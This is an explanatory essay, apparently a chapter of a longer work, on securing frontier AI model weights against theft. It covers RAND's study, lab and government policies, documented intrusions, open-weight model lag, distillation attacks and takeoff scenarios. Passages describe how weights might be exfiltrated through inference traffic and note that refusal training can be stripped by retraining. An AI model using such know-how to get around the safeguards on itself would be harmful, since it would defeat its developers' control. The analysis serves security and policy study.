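In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights against hackers and dishonest staff. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published a similar framework in December. Both base the precautions a company must take on what its models can do.

Under its policy, Anthropic could train or store a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, only if its security made it unlikely that attackers other than states could steal the weights. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) explains why preventing theft matters for safety as well as for profit. Nobody has found a way to train a model to refuse requests that survives cheap retraining by someone who has the weights. Until someone invents safety training that no later method can undo, teaching a model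 to refuse dangerous requests protects the public only while its weights stay secret.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with the most computation. President Trump revoked the executive order that same month, and his administration abandoned the export rule in May.

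California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they stop people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for a register of every device that stores unreleased weights. Neither document requires developers to keep their weights secret rather than release them.

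### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND's 2024 study focused on model weights and left out training data, source code and model designs. Its researchers chose weights partly for their value and partly because weights are easier to guard than a laboratory's other secrets. Many people need to know a model's design, and an engineer can leave with it in their head. Companies often buy training data or collect it from public sources, so they don't have exclusive control of it. But few people need to read the weights, because a program can run the model for them without letting them copy the file.

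The size of modern models also helps protect them. RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about six months, while copying AlexNet would have taken 32 minutes.

A popular service can't operate under such a limit. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so a company that sends 330 million of them a day sends about 2 terabytes of text, and a patient thief might hide the weights in that traffic. RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the measures needed to do so might take five years to develop. In the meantime, they wanted laboratories to take simpler steps within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people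 access them. The laboratories had not fully taken these steps.

The study was mainly about models that did not exist yet. Sella Nevo, one of its authors, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it seemed "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. This was a good forecast, as the presenter of 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

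RAND's reasoning spread quickly, but partly among people who already knew one another. When Wasil and colleagues used weight theft as an emergency scenario in July 2024, they quoted RAND's argument in a footnote to explain why weights needed special attention. That month, staff from two American security agencies, CISA and the NSA, joined Nevo on a panel described in RAND's *AI Security* (2024). Nevo and Dan Lahav, who had worked together on the 2024 study, also helped write *AI Security Priorities*, for which more than 20 experts and officials ranked what the field should do. They ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. Lahav's company sells security tests to laboratories, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

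The agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. The laboratories' spending is better evidence. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which reprints a Reuters report from November 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work that August.

### What intruders have reached

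As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They presumably did not count LLaMA, which leaked from people Meta had trusted with it. Press reports from 2026 describe a good deal of spying, but none of the cases below is known to have involved copying a weight file. The details of these cases come mostly from NDTV.

| When | Who got in | What they reached |
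|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An outside hacker, at OpenAI | Staff messages, including details of GPT-4 |
| Before March 2024 | A Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 | Thousands of pages about Google's AI technology, taken on behalf of China |
| July 2026 | Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI, at OpenAI | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and the main store of code |
| October 2026 | An OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room | Possibly conversations |
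| October 2026 | The start-up Cathedral Systems, at Anthropic | Staff messages, including discussion of models |

OpenAI says its main code repository does not contain weights. It also says it has no sign that the accused engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the news site Vox. Prosecutors charged him under a law against secret recording and have not accused him of stealing trade secrets.

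These intruders may have taken messages and documents because laboratories guard those less carefully than model files, not because spies prefer ideas to weights. The absence of a known theft is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an intelligence service that copied a model would keep quiet and the owner might never find out. Suppose spies had stolen one important model a year for three years, and each theft had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public. With these invented figures, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that none of the thefts had become public.

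### A free model a few months later

In 2019 critics of OpenAI argued that withholding GPT-2 had little point because others could soon rebuild it. Today's skeptics can point to open-weight models, which anyone may download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released five months earlier, scores just over 153.

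If a theft takes a month, the thief gains about three months over someone who waits for a comparable open-weight model, which is free. The figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show a larger gain for some abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

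| Ability | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models trail | Time a thief saves if the theft takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months | 2 months |
| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Hacking (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months | about 6 months |
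| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months |

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, compared scores on public tests with scores on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. It puts the true gap at almost twice what the public tests suggest. It also cautions that outside companies run the open models for many of the private tests, and that some may run them badly, which would make the gap look too large.

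A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest model is. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

Measured in money rather than months, theft could save far more than it would have with GPT-3. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which someone who wants the newest model immediately and can't buy it would have to spend. But the saving would shrink quickly if costs keep falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Karpathy found for GPT-2. A model that costs $300 million to train today would then cost $120 million in a year and $48 million in two. The cost of running a model with the same performance falls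 too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year.

So the replication objection holds only for people who can wait. Whether a few months matter depends on how people use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could use it for defence before attackers had anything similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, could turn Firefox repairs that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If a closed model could do this six months earlier, defenders had six months to speed up their repairs, provided nobody stole the model.

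The objection also depends on companies continuing to give their models away. The students who remade GPT-2 needed only a published method and borrowed chips, but people can download a model like Kimi K2.6 only if a company pays to train it and then publishes it. Most of the strongest open models come from China, where six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

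Some of those companies may be changing course. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The Chinese government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft rules could also limit "world-leading" language models abroad. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the cheapest lawful way to get a strong model would again be to train one, and the incentive to steal one would be much stronger.

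### Learning from a model's answers

Followers may be catching up partly by using the leaders' own products. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six companies in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quotes the agencies calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

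Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains that distillers try to work out how a model reasons as well as collecting its answers. Securing the weight file cannot prevent this, because the model has to answer its customers.

The owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them. But distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop.

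Distillation weakens the case for stealing weights, but it can't fully replace theft. The distiller still needs chips and a decent model to start from, and Chinese models were still six and a half months behind American ones in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Distillation is also hard to account for when calculating what a thief saves, because it violates companies' terms of service and so isn't clearly lawful, but it doesn't require breaking into anything.

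Criminals who only want to use a model have an even cheaper option in underground markets, where sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. The companies look for abuse and block accounts, but some sellers promise a free replacement. Buyers still have to get past the model's refusals, so stolen accounts are more useful for ordinary fraud than for getting help with a weapon.

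### Methods against weights, again

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner revived the argument that ideas matter most. He argued that the training methods laboratories were then developing would be worth as much as 10 or 100 times more computing power. He thought that failing to protect these methods was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He wanted laboratories to guard weights too, but thought weight theft would matter most once models could do AI research themselves.

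He had made a similar complaint inside the company. In 2023 he wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the hacker got into the company's messages that year, according to NDTV.

If better algorithms halve the computation needed about every eight months, an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the tenfold saving in Aschenbrenner's figures takes a little over two years and the hundredfold saving about four and a half. A rival without the methods should then be years behind. Yet Chinese developers trail by about six months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. The methods may already be leaking, in which case laboratories should guard them far better, or good researchers may soon rediscover them, in which case guarding them achieves little. This comparison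 can't show which explanation is right, partly because much of that computing power serves customers rather than training models.

Joshua Saxe, another former OpenAI researcher, told Vox that staff conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruders never get the weights, as Lebanon24 reports. Companies can also get methods lawfully by hiring people who remember them, even if those people bring no files. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes frequent moves between companies and a lawsuit between OpenAI and Apple over employees who allegedly took confidential files to their new jobs.

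A competitor may therefore be able to acquire methods lawfully for no more than a salary, but it cannot lawfully obtain the newest weights without training a model itself. That is a good reason to put more effort into protecting weights than methods, even if methods are worth as much. RAND's point about feasibility supports the same conclusion.

Guarding ideas also makes it harder for a laboratory to recruit and do research. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage discoveries. Bostrom predicted in 2017 that projects that keep secrets would face this difficulty. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Letting only a few programs read the weights slows research much less than forbidding researchers to talk to one another.

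### When models help to build models

Laboratories' daily work now offers some evidence on whether Yudkowsky's sudden leap could happen. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Leading laboratories also rely on their models for much of their programming. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They considered it plausible that progress would speed up dramatically before 2030 if AI systems began to accelerate AI research.

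In a fast enough takeoff, the leader might finish before a stolen copy was of any use, which would revive the old reason for ignoring thieves in a new form. Open models lag the leader by four months, so a follower with enough computing power might have time to respond to a six-month takeoff, but the leader would finish a two-month takeoff first. However, a thief who copied a model that does research would gain some of the leader's research capacity as well as its product.

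How much the thief gained would depend on computing power, because automated researchers run on chips. In Bostrom's model, the owner reaches the end 18 months after the crossover, and a thief who matches the owner's efforts finishes one month later. If progress were instead proportional to computing power and the thief had half as much as the owner, a copy taken at the crossover and set up in a month would finish 37 months after the crossover, 19 months behind the original. A copy taken two months before the owner finished would be only three months behind.

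A national rival could be better placed than the 16-to-1 ratio suggests, because American computing power is divided among competitors. If five American companies shared it equally and China put half of its chips into one project, each American company would have about six times as much computing power as the Chinese project. If that project stole a model two months before the end, it would finish about a year behind, compared with one month in Bostrom's model when computing power is equal. The thief's need for chips therefore protects the owner well against early thefts and poorly equipped thieves, but much less well against a well-equipped rival who steals late.

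Criminals can also steal some computing power. LB.ua reports that hackers, including a Chinese espionage group, have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. A few hijacked servers would be enough to run a stolen model for a fraud ring, but far too few for a project to automate AI research.

### Companies without a state guard

The expectation that governments would take over the most important projects has also returned, and some now propose that they should. Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025),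 because they expected rivals to sabotage such a project rather than let it win. A state project would also attract capable spies, as the Manhattan Project did.

At the end of 2026, private companies were still responsible for protecting model weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that these companies lack some of a state's resources, including classified intelligence about who is trying to break in. The companies try to make up for this by hiring. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and OpenAI reportedly hired from the CIA.

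Meanwhile, the American government has disbanded a joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce departments against technology theft, even though spies from China, Russia and the Gulf were targeting AI companies more often, according to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. People who stay silent about weight theft because they expect the state to handle it are relying on protection that companies do not yet have.

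### Was the earlier neglect a mistake?

People who doubt the importance of weight theft today make good arguments, but most of those arguments were stronger before 2019, and laboratories that left their weights unguarded then were right not to worry. A free model that is four months behind the best gives companies a reason not to steal today, and in 2015 the free model was often the best in the world. Chinese companies now need expensive chips to make full use of a stolen leading model, which makes stealing one less useful. In 2015, a thief could have retrained the model in a few days on a gaming computer instead of stealing it.

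This defence is less convincing for writers about superintelligence. The present doubts are all weakest when the stolen model is the newest and the thief can't wait, and those writers were concerned with the newest model. When a lead could be decisive, a few months could matter. They could have worked this out in 2008 without knowing what a language model was, and Yudkowsky evidently had worked it out by 2017.

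How much the neglect mattered depends on how long good security takes to build. If RAND's estimate of five years is roughly right, a programme that started with RAND's study in 2024 would be ready in 2029, three years after Mythos. One that started when GPT-3 appeared in 2020 would have been ready in 2025. On these figures, the delay that mattered most came after 2020, when laboratories already held models worth stealing and few people treated protecting them as urgent.

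Much of the work could not have started earlier. In 2010 nobody knew that AI developers would need to protect files of several terabytes while using them to serve millions of customers over the internet, so a security system designed then would probably have been useless. But a security specialist who had spent the 2010s learning how AI laboratories work would have been useful whatever kind of AI the laboratories built. When Open Philanthropy looked for such a specialist in 2018, it could not find anyone to hire.
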